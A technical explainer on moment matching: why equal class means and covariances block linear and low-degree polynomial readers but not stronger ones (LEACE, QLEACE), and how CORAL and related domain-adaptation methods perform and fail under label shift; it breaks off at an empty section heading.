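# When Matching Means and Covariances Is Enough to Remove a Behaviour from a Model

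## Moments, readers and what equal moments guarantee

Moment matching is a family of methods for removing a machine-learning model's unwanted dependence on an attribute, such as the hospital that produced a scan, a job applicant's gender, or the toxic tone of some of the training text. These methods group the model's internal vectors by that attribute, then edit the vectors or train the model until the groups have the same average. Some also equalise the groups' variances and correlations. Researchers have applied moment matching to image classifiers that must work on a new kind of picture, to fairness in tabular data, to language-model embeddings and to generating less toxic text.

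Averages and covariances are easy to estimate, and the edit that equalises them often has a closed-form formula. But two groups of vectors can have the same averages and differ in almost every other way. This section is about what can still distinguish two groups with equal means, or with equal means and covariances. A theorem with a five-step proof gives part of the answer, and a few examples small enough to check by hand give much of the rest.

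### Representations, readers and moments

A neural network encodes each input as a vector of numbers called a representation. This vector may be the activations of one layer or an embedding that the network outputs for other programs to use. X denotes the representation of a random input and has d coordinates. Z denotes the concept, which is the attribute that an edit should make unreadable, such as gender, domain, class label or toxicity. The values of Z divide the inputs into classes.

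A reader is any function that takes the representation X as its input. Examples include an attacker's probe (a small classifier trained to predict the concept from X), a classifier for another task that runs on the same vectors, and the later layers of the network itself. Readers differ in strength. A linear reader computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, a quadratic reader can also use products of two coordinates, and a large enough multilayer network can approximate almost any function.

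The definition of removal depends on the choice of reader. A guarantee against linear readers does not require that X carry no information at all about Z. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, therefore fix a family of predictors in advance and ask how much the best member gains from the representation, compared with a guess that ignores it.

A moment is the average of a product of coordinates, and its order is the number of factors in the product. If E denotes the average over inputs, the first-order moments E[Xᵢ] are the means. The second-order moments E[XᵢXⱼ] give the covariances through Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[XᵢXⱼ] − E[Xᵢ]E[Xⱼ], so two classes with equal means have equal covariances exactly when their second moments are equal. Means and covariances are the low-order statistics of a distribution. Third moments reflect lopsidedness, and fourth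 moments are sensitive to rare, extreme values.

The number of moments grows quickly with the order, so matching all of them soon becomes impractical beyond the second order. A representation with 768 coordinates, a common size for a small language model, has 768 means, 295,296 distinct second moments and about 76 million distinct third moments.

### The equal-means theorem

A loss function provides a way to compare readers by assigning a penalty to each output given the true class, and training looks for the reader with the smallest average penalty. Squared error and the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression are convex in the reader's output, meaning that the loss at the midpoint between two outputs is never more than the average of their losses. For cross-entropy, the output is the raw score before conversion into a probability, so logistic regression counts as a linear reader. The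 baseline is a constant guess, which gives the same output for every input. With two equally common classes, the best constant guess under cross-entropy assigns each class a probability of one half, giving an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, per example.

A representation has linear guardedness with respect to a concept when no linear reader, scored by a convex loss, predicts the concept better than the best constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proved that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean vector. (LEACE is also the name of the paper's editing method, which equalises the class means while changing the vectors as little as possible.) The theorem also covers Fair PCA and two other older methods, which meet this condition given suitable settings, although their inventors had not proved it.

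The condition that all class means are equal has two other forms that are useful in practice. For each coordinate and each class z, the covariance between Xᵢ and the indicator of that class equals P(Z = z) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = z] − E[Xᵢ]). All class means are therefore equal exactly when these covariances are all zero, which can be checked from the single matrix that contains them. Belrose and colleagues also show that the class means are equal exactly when a fairness property holds, namely that every linear reader has the same average output in every class. The spread of the outputs around that average can still differ between classes, and this causes most of the problems described below.

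### From linear readers to polynomials

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to polynomial readers. A polynomial reader of degree N outputs, for each class, a constant plus a weighted sum of products of at most N coordinates. Linear readers have degree 1 and quadratic readers have degree 2. If all moments up to order N are equal across the classes, no polynomial reader of degree N beats the best constant guess under a convex loss. Matching covariances as well as means therefore extends the guarantee from linear to quadratic readers, which is the purpose of QLEACE, the paper's method for equalising both.

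The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of f(Y) is at least f(E[Y]) for any convex function f and random quantity Y. Let η be any polynomial reader of degree N, and let L be any convex loss.

1. Split the expected loss by class. It equals the sum over classes z of P(Z = z) · E[L(η(X), z) | Z = z].
2. Apply Jensen's inequality inside each class. The average loss in class z is at least L(E[η(X) | Z = z], z), the loss at the reader's average output for that class.
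3. Write out the average output. Since η is a sum of products of at most N coordinates, E[η(X) | Z = z] is a constant plus a weighted sum of the moments of class z, up to order N. Nothing else about the class enters.
4. Use the assumption. These moments are the same in every class, so the average output is the same vector c in every class.
5. Combine. The expected loss of η is at least the sum over z of P(Z = z) · L(c, z), which is the loss of a reader that always outputs c. No constant guess can do better than the best constant guess, and so neither can η.

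For N = 1, this is the original argument for equal means. Replacing every vector with the mean of its class never raises a linear reader's expected loss. When the class means are equal, this replacement makes all the vectors identical, so the reader cannot use them to distinguish the classes.

The converse also holds for cross-entropy, as the gradient of the loss at the best constant guess shows. This guess assigns each class its overall frequency, and the reader puts no weight on the coordinates. For the weights that feed the score of class z, the gradient at this point is P(Z = z) · (E[X] − E[X | Z = z]). If the constant guess is optimal, this gradient must be zero, because otherwise a small step against it would lower the loss. Each class mean must therefore equal the overall mean. Quirke and Belrose extend the argument to degree N, where the gradient contains the difference between the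 corresponding higher moments.

Every reader fails to recover the concept if and only if the classes have the same distribution. Quirke and Belrose describe this as transporting each class onto one common distribution, after which the representation carries no information about the concept. For Gaussian classes, equal means and covariances are enough, because the mean and covariance fully determine a Gaussian. However, the theorems don't require a network's activations to be Gaussian, and ordinary training doesn't make them Gaussian.

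He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that an editor estimates the class means from a sample, so guardedness is guaranteed on that sample but not automatically on new data. A linear probe fails on the fitting sample by construction, so its failure there is not evidence about anything else.

### Three examples to check by hand

In a two-dimensional example, class A consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with the two points in each class equally likely. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so by the equal-means theorem no linear reader beats a constant guess under a convex loss. Each coordinate also has variance 1 in both classes, but the covariance between the coordinates is +1 in class A and −1 in class B. A quadratic reader can therefore separate the classes without error by using the product x₁x₂, which is +1 at both points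 of A and −1 at both points of B. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a trained vision model, where removing the linear signal could leave information in the covariance that a quadratic reader recovered.

Matching the covariances too would rule out the product, but the two classes can still differ in higher moments. Let the representation be a single number. In class A it is −1 or +1 with equal chance. In class B it is −√2, 0 or +√2, with chances 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both classes are symmetric, so their means and third moments are zero. The variance of A is 1, and the variance of B is 1/4 · 2 + 1/4 · 2 = 1. All moments up to order 3 therefore agree, and no linear, quadratic or cubic reader beats a constant guess under a convex loss. But the polynomial (x² − 1)² is 0 at both points of A and 1 at all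 three points of B. It has degree 4, the first order at which the moments differ, since the fourth moment is 1 in A and 2 in B. A neural network could compute an equivalent function with a few units. For any N, one can build two classes that have matching moments up to order N and do not overlap.

Both examples are consistent with the theorems, because in each of them the successful reader has a higher degree than the matched moments. A subtler gap concerns the word "convex". Let class A take the value 3 with chance 1/4 and −1 with chance 3/4, and let class B be its mirror image, −3 with chance 1/4 and 1 with chance 3/4. Both classes have mean zero and variance 3, yet the rule "negative means A, positive means B" is right 75% of the time, against 50% for a constant guess. Equal means and covariances therefore don't guarantee that a simple threshold will do no better than chance.

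The theorem still holds here. Suppose we fit a logistic regression with score w · x for class B. Three quarters of the points lie on the correct side of zero at distance 1, and one quarter lie on the wrong side at distance 3. The average cross-entropy loss is 3/4 · ln(1 + e^(−w)) + 1/4 · ln(1 + e^(3w)). This is 0.693 at w = 0, the same as the loss of the constant guess, and 0.997 at w = 1. The few errors are so far from the threshold that the loss they add cancels the gain from the many correct answers, so the best weight is exactly zero. The theorem does not cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss and counts an error at distance 3 the same as an error at distance 0.1.

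The same gap appears in the example with equal third moments. The best threshold on x is right 62.5% of the time, the best rule based on the sign of a quadratic 75%, and the best based on the sign of a cubic 87.5%. Yet none of these polynomials beats the constant guess under a convex loss.

### Accuracy needs its own guarantee

Outliers can produce the mirror-image example in real data. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, study a method that removes from word embeddings the direction joining two class means. They observe that a few outliers can pull a mean away from the bulk of its class. Removing that direction then equalises the means but leaves most points of the two classes on opposite sides of a line, so a linear classifier can still separate them fairly well.

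Their remedy replaces the mean with the Tukey median, a point chosen so that even the half-space through it with the fewest of the class's points contains as many as possible. After projection along the line between the two classes' Tukey medians, any linear classifier makes at least n/(d + 1) errors when each class has n points in d dimensions. For 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions, that is 25 errors. No single projection can guarantee many more in the worst case, which suggests that accuracy is hard to control without assumptions about the data. The Tukey median is also slow to compute in high dimensions, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues used the mean in their experiments, where it worked well against linear classifiers.

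Approximate guardedness allows readers only a small improvement in cross-entropy over a constant guess, but a small improvement can accompany perfect accuracy. Suppose a reader assigns probability 0.51 to the correct class every time. Its cross-entropy is 0.673, barely below the 0.693 of a constant guess, and its accuracy is 100%. Ravfogel and colleagues use this construction to argue for a separate definition based on accuracy. They show that if two classes are equally common and no linear reader's accuracy exceeds that of a constant guess by ε or more, then the predictions of any linear yes-or-no classifier for another task are nearly independent of the concept, with a total gap between the groups of at most 4ε.

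For vectors whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, theoretical computer scientists know fairly precisely how many orders of moments must match before every linear threshold falls close to chance. A distribution is k-wise independent if any k of its coordinates behave jointly like fair coin flips, so that its moments up to order k match those of fair coins. *Bounded Independence Fools Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Gopalan and colleagues, 2009) proves that the average output of any linear threshold on such a distribution is within ε of its average on fair coins once k reaches a constant times log²(1/ε)/ε². An earlier lower bound by Benjamini, Gurel-Gurevich and Peled shows that this dependence on ε is right up to logarithmic factors, even for a simple majority vote. For ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε² alone is 100. Means and covariances correspond to k = 2, which is far too small for this kind of theorem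 to give a useful guarantee.

AUROC, another common measure, is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. He and colleagues note that the convex-loss theorem does not cover AUROC either. In the mirror-image example, the raw value x ranks a random member of B above a random member of A with probability 9/16, or about 0.56, but an optimally fitted logistic probe outputs a constant and scores exactly 0.5. An auditor who reports only the fitted probe's score would record chance performance, even though a simple threshold is right three times out of four on the same data.

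### Three ways to test a removal

A guarantee about convex losses and readers of a fixed degree is precise, but in practice people usually worry about what happens to the representation afterwards. Moment-matching methods face three tests of this, and passing one is little evidence of passing the others.

The stronger-reader test keeps the edited representation fixed and trains a more expressive reader on it, such as a quadratic classifier, a kernel method or a multilayer network. In an early example, Haghighatkhah and colleagues equalised the class means of word embeddings, but a nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6% accuracy. The reader has to be trained afresh on the edited vectors, because an old probe may fail only because the signal has moved. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), which removes concepts through many small edits, retrains its nonlinear probe from scratch every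 eight rounds for this reason. Once an edit has removed the easiest signal, a new probe can find what remains. An edit that defeats one kind of strong reader may not defeat another. Belrose and colleagues note that earlier erasers built against one kernel did not generalise well to other kernels. They conjecture that no practical edit can stop a general nonlinear reader without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

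The same network's later layers are a separate case, because they were never trained to find the concept but do apply nonlinear functions to whatever they receive. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a little nonlinearity can be enough to recover the concept. Suppose a four-way softmax classifier, with one weight vector for each quadrant, is applied to the earlier example of four points (±1, ±1). Its raw scores are linear in the representation, so each has the same average in both classes. But the quadrant with the highest score, which is the classifier's final answer, completely determines the class, and a second linear classifier that receives this answer only has to group opposite quadrants together.

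They then tried the construction on short biographies encoded by the language model BERT, with gender as the concept. After the erasure, linear models predicted gender at most 2% better than always guessing the majority class, but a softmax layer with four to eight outputs, followed by a linear classifier, recovered it almost perfectly. The researchers had trained that softmax layer to recover gender, so a layer trained for another task might not do the same. They also prove that the predictions of a downstream classifier with only two possible answers leak no more about the concept than a linear model could read directly, at least for a simplified family of classifiers.

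For language models, the outcome of interest is often the generated text, and a removal can succeed on a linear probe without succeeding on the text, or the reverse. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines a soft filter that shrinks some directions of the activations without deleting any. This edit is invertible, so a newly fitted linear reader can undo it by rescaling its weights, and the concept stays as accessible as before. The rest of the network keeps its old weights but receives different inputs, so its behaviour may still change. The paper also found that LEACE reduced the accuracy of fresh linear probes, but that experiment generated no text, so it does not show how LEACE affects behaviour.

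Equal moments describe the vectors at the time of the edit and don't constrain the vectors that the network produces after further training changes its weights. Belrose and colleagues left open whether training under a linear constraint would lead a network to encode the protected attribute nonlinearly. In networks that compute logical clauses, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could restore an erased clause. The weights moved consistently along the line of the original erasure, which random drift would not explain well. Those erasures changed weights instead of matching moments, so the effect may differ in size for moment matching, but they show that testing only the edited model can miss a recovery that ordinary fine-tuning would cause.

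## CORAL: matching covariances between a training and a test domain

A classifier trained to recognise office objects from an online shop's product photographs tends to make more mistakes on webcam pictures of the same objects. Each kind of picture is a domain, and the goal is to stop the classifier's errors from depending on the domain. In unsupervised domain adaptation, a developer has labelled examples from one domain, the source, but only unlabelled examples from another, the target, where the classifier will be used.

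The concept Z is now the domain. Unlike in concept erasure, the aim is for the classifier to be about equally accurate on webcam pictures and shop photographs, and it does no harm if a reader can still tell them apart. Equal moments are only a means to similar accuracy. Without target labels, the developer cannot check whether matching has put webcam keyboards with the shop's keyboards or with its laptops.

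### Whitening and recolouring

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, is a five-step procedure that changes the source features so that their covariance matrix equals that of the target features. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, motivate it with a target domain of Western films, in which most people wear hats. Features that respond to heads are correlated there with features that respond to hats, and CORAL gives the source features the same correlation before any classifier is trained on them.

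1. Standardise each feature within each domain to mean 0 and variance 1. The means now agree, but the correlations between features may still differ.
2. Compute the covariance matrices C_S of the source and C_T of the target.
3. Whiten the source by multiplying its features by C_S^(−1/2), which makes them uncorrelated.
4. Recolour the result by multiplying it by C_T^(1/2), which gives it the target's covariance.
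5. Train a classifier on the recoloured source features with their original labels, and apply it to the target features as they are.

Suppose two features have variance 1 in both domains, with a correlation of 0.6 in the source and −0.6 in the target. Along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the source has variance 1.6 and the target 0.4. Along (1, −1), these values are reversed. Whitening divides the source's first component by √1.6 and its second by √0.4, and recolouring then multiplies them by √0.4 and √1.6 respectively. Together, these steps halve every source point's component along (1, 1) and double its component along (1, −1). For example, (1, 1) moves to (0.5, 0.5), and (1, −1) moves to (2, −2). The source correlation is now −0.6, as in the target.

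In practice, Sun and colleagues add a constant λ to the diagonal of both covariance matrices, because a covariance estimated from few examples may have no inverse. Their setting of λ = 1 can leave the covariances far from matched. In the example above, it changes the source correlation from 0.6 to about 0.07, whereas an exact match would change it to −0.6. But accuracy hardly changed on the two domain shifts for which they varied λ between 0 and 1, so the benefit there did not depend on an exact match.

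Many linear maps produce the same covariance, because rotating the whitened data before recolouring it leaves the final covariance unchanged. CORAL recolours the whitened data without rotating it. The Gaussian optimal transport map, also called linear optimal transport, uses the rotation that moves the points least in squared distance, and it also matches the means. The two maps coincide in the example because both covariance matrices have the same principal directions. The covariances contain no information about which rotation would align points with the same label across the two domains.

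### The Deep CORAL loss

CORAL edits features that a network has already computed. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, instead train the network to produce features whose covariances agree. For a layer with d coordinates, the loss is

L_CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖²_F / (4d²),

where the squared Frobenius norm ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. In the two-feature example, each off-diagonal entry differs by 1.2, so the loss is 2 · 1.44 / 16 = 0.18. During training, each batch contains labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and the network minimises

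L = L_class + Σᵢ λᵢ L_CORAL,ᵢ,

where L_class is the classification loss on the source examples and the sum runs over the layers to align. The weight λᵢ sets how much source accuracy the developer will give up for alignment. Sun and Saenko chose it so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training.

The classification loss is necessary because a network could reduce the CORAL loss to zero by mapping every input to the same point, which would make the classes impossible to tell apart. In Sun and Saenko's training runs, the CORAL loss did not fall steadily and mostly kept the domains from drifting apart. When they set its weight to zero, the distance between the covariances grew to at least 100 times its size in the network trained with the CORAL loss.

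The loss also ignores the means, because adding a constant to every vector does not change the covariance. If all the target vectors lay far to one side of the source vectors, the CORAL loss could be zero even though a linear classifier could separate the domains perfectly. Linear CORAL avoids this by standardising the features, whereas Deep CORAL relies on the rest of the training to keep the means close together.

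### The results of 2016

Sun and colleagues first tested linear CORAL on ten kinds of object in four image domains, which give twelve source–target pairs. With hand-designed image features and a linear classifier, average accuracy rose from 37.8% without adaptation to 46.7%. The best of the five older methods compared reached 45.9%. Accuracy rose most, from 56.4% to 85.9%, between two similar domains, with DSLR photos as the source and webcam photos as the target.

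Adaptation improved accuracy much less when the features came from a deep network. On the Office dataset, which has 31 kinds of object and three domains, a fine-tuned network without adaptation averaged 70.1% accuracy, linear CORAL on its features 70.4%, and Deep CORAL 72.1%. On the two shifts towards the shop photographs, linear CORAL was 2.6 and 1.6 points less accurate than the unadapted network.

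The object-detection experiments used linear discriminant analysis, which computes a detector's weights as C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where C is the covariance of the features, μ₁ is their mean for the object and μ₀ their mean for the background, so a covariance from the wrong domain distorts the weights. Sun and colleagues replaced C⁻¹ with a product of source and target terms, C_T^(−1/2)C_S^(−1/2). For detectors trained on DSLR pictures and tested on webcam pictures, mean average precision was 37.7 for the baseline, which used background statistics from 10,000 unrelated photographs, 66.5 with the source domain's own statistics, and 67.1 with the adapted version. For detectors trained on computer-rendered objects, the source's own statistics gave 30.8 and the adapted version 27.9. Most of the improvement over the baseline therefore came from discarding the unrelated statistics, and little or none from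 using the target's covariance.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that CORAL captures only second-order statistics and may not preserve higher-order structure in the data. They add that it works fairly well in practice and can be combined with other alignment losses.

### Tuning without target labels

Many early comparisons in this field were too favourable because researchers chose settings using target labels, which a developer may not have. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) is a stricter test of 20 shallow methods, which work on fixed features instead of training a network. It has four simulated shifts and eight real datasets, with 51 source–target pairs in all.

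Lalou and colleagues chose each method's settings using a score that requires no target labels. Circular validation worked best for CORAL and linear optimal transport. It adapts from source to target, predicts the target labels, adapts back using those predictions, and counts how many of the true source labels it recovers. However, they used target accuracy to choose which score to pair with each method, which gives their results a small advantage over real use.

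The simulated data isolate four kinds of shift. Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the correct label at each point. Target shift, or label shift, changes the proportions of the classes. Conditional shift changes the inputs within each class. Under subspace shift, the domains agree only after projection onto some direction. The table gives accuracy on the target domain.

| Data | No adaptation | CORAL | Linear optimal transport | Trained on target labels |
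|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated covariate shift | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Simulated target shift | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Simulated conditional shift | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Simulated subspace shift | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Office31 (objects) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| OfficeHome (objects) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| MNIST/USPS (digits) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
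| 20Newsgroup (text) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Amazon Review (text) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mushrooms (tabular) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Phishing (tabular) | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Brain–computer interface | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

CORAL and linear optimal transport both gain ten points under conditional shift, which mapping methods are designed to handle. They lose 12 to 15 points under covariate and target shift. Under covariate shift, the loss occurs because the source labels were already correct, and moving the source points put some labels where the target has the other class. Under subspace shift, the target is a mirror image of the source, so the unadapted classifier is wrong on most points. Neither method can correct this, because their matrices have positive determinants and a reflection requires a negative one.

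On the eight real datasets, neither CORAL nor linear optimal transport did worse than the unadapted classifier. Average accuracy is 0.65 without adaptation, 0.69 with CORAL, 0.71 with linear optimal transport and 0.87 with target labels, so CORAL closes about 18% of the gap and linear optimal transport about 25%. Most of the gain comes from three datasets: the digits, the newsgroup texts and the brain signals. The two methods still had the best average ranks of all 20, with linear optimal transport first. Lalou and colleagues recommend them, along with two other linear methods, as safe defaults when the type of shift is unknown. The simulations suggest a narrower conclusion, that the methods were safe on eight datasets where the harmful shifts were mild or mixed with others.

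Lalou and colleagues also ran Deep CORAL on four of the datasets. It raised accuracy from 0.85 to 0.93 on the digits and from 0.58 to 0.59 on OfficeHome, but left it unchanged at 0.77 on Office31 and 0.54 on the brain signals. These figures come from a single split of the data, which is not enough for a significance test.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer image adaptation methods are more accurate than Deep CORAL, which reached 72.1% on Office-31 in 2016. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (Chaddad, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes Deep CORAL among the well-known methods it reviews, but the highest accuracy in its own Office-31 runs was 91.6%, from a method that refines a transformer's predictions on the target domain. Part of the improvement comes from newer networks.

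CORAL can still be among the best adaptation methods outside image recognition. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026) trained networks on simulated radiation spectra and tested them on spectra from two handheld detectors. Deep CORAL raised accuracy for all five network architectures on both detectors, by about 10 points on average. It raised a convolutional network's accuracy on one detector from 0.800 to 0.937, the best result of the seven adaptation methods for that network.

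In a third task, the network had to estimate the composition of mixtures of up to 14 isotopes, with source spectra from one simulator and target spectra from another. Deep CORAL raised the score for two architectures and lowered it for three, always by less than two points. The domains were no closer before adaptation than in the other tasks, and a linear classifier on the unadapted features distinguished the two simulators with an AUROC above 0.99. A large measurable gap between domains is thus a poor guide to how much matching will help. Lalor and colleagues also kept the labels of their target validation data, so a developer without target labels may see smaller gains.

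Under some shifts, adaptation methods in general fail to help. In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) predicted people's moods from smartphone and wristband data collected in three annual waves. On a wave held out from training, the best adaptation methods averaged an AUROC of 0.529, against 0.538 for the best ordinary models. The waves differed in participants, devices, protocol and labelling, so alignment had no single change to undo.

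### What more moments add

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can match higher moments. It passes both samples through a fixed nonlinear function, called a feature map, and measures the distance between the average outputs. With a polynomial kernel of degree 2, the feature map contains products of two coordinates, and Sun and colleagues note that the result is similar to the CORAL objective. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD compares moments of every order, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Deep adaptation networks (DAN) add this stronger penalty to the classification loss, so comparing DAN with Deep CORAL gives some idea of how much matching the third and higher moments helps.

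Matching moments beyond the covariance has helped little on images. Sun and Saenko report 71.3% accuracy on the Office dataset for DAN, which matches higher moments, and 72.1% for Deep CORAL, with both methods applied to the same layer. In the benchmark of Lalou and colleagues, DAN was less accurate than Deep CORAL on all four datasets, scoring 0.86 against 0.93 on the digits.

On the radiation spectra, by contrast, DAN beat Deep CORAL in eight of the ten comparisons on real detectors. Its average gain over no adaptation was about 12 points, and Deep CORAL's was about 10. The two-point difference may not come from higher moments, since DAN's Gaussian kernel also penalises a difference in means, which the Deep CORAL loss leaves out.

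Among the shallow methods, general optimal transport matches far more than two moments because it pairs individual source and target points. On the simulated conditional shift, two such methods reached 0.82, the same as training on target labels, while CORAL reached 0.76. One variant that also uses the source classes reached 0.97 on the newsgroup texts. But the three variants lost between two and eight points on Amazon reviews, and their average ranks were 8 to 10, against 5 for CORAL. Closer matching gives the method more ways to move a class to the wrong place and more settings to tune without labels.

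### A perfect match with the wrong labels

Even matching all moments can fail completely. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single feature. The source is uniform on (−1, 0), with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below. The target is uniform on (1, 2), with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. One simple rule, "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2", classifies both domains without error.

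Adding 1 to every source point and subtracting 1 from every target point aligns the two domains, making both uniform on (0, 1). All their moments then agree, and a point's value no longer reveals which domain it came from. But label 1 now occupies the upper half of the interval in the source and the lower half in the target. Any answer a classifier gives at a point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its source and target errors always sum to 1. Training on the source drives the source error to 0 and the target error to 1.

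Simple moment matching has exactly this problem. The two domains have the same variance and their means differ by 2, so matching both moments adds 2 to every source point. The reflection x → 1 − x would also map the source exactly onto the target and, unlike the translation, would put every label in the right place. No statistic of the unlabelled data shows which map is correct. Optimal transport, which chooses the map that moves points least, would wrongly choose the translation, because it moves points by an average squared distance of 4, compared with 4.33 for the reflection.

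*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that the same ambiguity can arise in the choice of features. In its example, the inputs have two coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 when the second is positive. The two coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each coordinate alone has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly. On the target, a classifier that uses the second coordinate is always right, while one that uses the first is always wrong.

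Zhao and colleagues express the missing condition as an upper bound. Let ε_S and ε_T be a classifier's errors in the two domains, and f_S and f_T the correct labelling rules. Then

ε_T ≤ ε_S + d(S, T) + min(E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|),

where d(S, T) measures how well a family of yes-or-no rules can separate the domains, and E_S and E_T are averages over the source and the target. Training on labelled source data reduces the first term, and alignment aims at the second. The third is the disagreement between the labelling rules, which the developer cannot observe and which alignment can increase. In the interval example it is 1 after the alignment. For CORAL even the second term is uncertain, because matching covariances controls d(S, T) only under further assumptions about the distributions.

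### When the class proportions differ

The conflict is unavoidable when class proportions differ between the domains. If a representation has the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses it predicts each class equally often in both. Suppose class 1 makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. The differences between the classifier's share of class 1 predictions and these two percentages add up to at least 40 points, so its error rates on the source and target sum to at least 0.4.

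Zhao and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers imperfect alignment. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Whenever the label proportions are further apart than the representations,

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(representations))².

The proof compares the true label proportions with the proportions of the classifier's answers. The answers cannot differ between domains by more than the representations do, and within each domain the distance between answers and true labels is at most the square root of the error. The triangle inequality then links the true proportions in the two domains. For label proportions of 50% and 90% with perfect alignment, the bound is about 0.07, much weaker than the 0.4 obtained by direct counting. Zhao and colleagues note that the bound is not always tight.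 It also holds when source and target pass through different maps, so it applies to CORAL, which transforms only the source.

A small example shows how much matching only the mean and variance can increase the error. Suppose class 0 is normally distributed around −1 and class 1 around +1, each with standard deviation 0.5 in both domains. A threshold at 0 misclassifies 2.3% of points in either domain, so no adaptation is necessary. With the proportions above, the source has mean 0 and the target has mean 0.8. Matching the source's mean and variance to the target's moves the midpoint between the source classes, and with it the threshold, to 0.8. About 34% of the target's class 1 then falls on the wrong side of the threshold, and the target error rises from 2.3% to 31%.

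Zhao and colleagues observed a milder version of this on handwritten and street-number digits, whose class proportions differ between datasets. They used adversarial training, in which the network learns features that don't let a classifier tell the two domains apart. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving.

### Matching within classes

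The natural response is to match each class separately and let the overall distributions differ. Luo and Ren (2024) prove in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that if the class proportions differ and no class's distribution is a linear combination of the others, no representation can match the domains both overall and within every class. The overall distribution is a mixture of the class distributions weighted by the class proportions, so even if every class matches, different proportions give a different mixture.

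Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, prove a guarantee for within-class matching. If every class has the same distribution in both domains, any classifier's source and target errors sum to at most twice its error on the source class where it does worst. The developer can estimate this worst-class error from source labels alone.

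Matching classes in a target domain is difficult without labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead reweight the source, giving each source example of class y the weight w_y = P_T(y)/P_S(y), which is the class's proportion in the target divided by its proportion in the source. During training, they align the target with this reweighted source.

They estimate the weights from the classifier's confusion matrix on the source and the frequencies of its predictions on the target. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time in each of two equally common source classes, and predicts class 1 for 82% of target examples. The weights must satisfy 0.45w₁ + 0.05w₀ = 0.82 and 0.05w₁ + 0.45w₀ = 0.18, which gives w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2, so class 1 makes up 90% of the target. In the calculation with two normal distributions, the reweighted source already has the target's mean and variance, so moment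 matching leaves every point in place and a threshold at 0 keeps its error of 2.3%.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues added the weights to adversarial methods, not to CORAL. On 100 digit tasks with artificially skewed classes, the reweighted version of one standard method was more accurate than the original on every task, by 6.55 points on average. On the object dataset Office-Home, they kept only 30% of the examples in half of the source classes. Accuracy was then 51.3% without adaptation, 51.8% with the standard method and 57.6% with the reweighted version. Reweighting added only one to three points on the original datasets, whose classes are fairly balanced. All these figures use the best test accuracy during training, which a developer could not identify without target labels.

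The weights are correct only if each class has the same distribution in both domains. The interval example breaks this condition. Both domains contain the two classes in equal proportions, so the true weights are all 1 and reweighting changes nothing. A classifier that is perfect on the aligned source still gets every target point wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues can infer a within-class match from a reweighted overall match if each class occupies its own region of the representation and that region is the same in both domains. Checking that condition requires some target labels.

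## Two theorems on when a few matching moments bound the error

A classifier's error can differ between the source and target domains even when they share one labelling rule, because the target may contain many more inputs of the kind the classifier gets wrong. Two theorems bound this difference using a finite list of moments. The first requires both distributions to be close to the most spread-out distribution with the same moments, and the second requires the labelling rule to fit tightly between two low-degree polynomials.

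### Equal moments with no overlap

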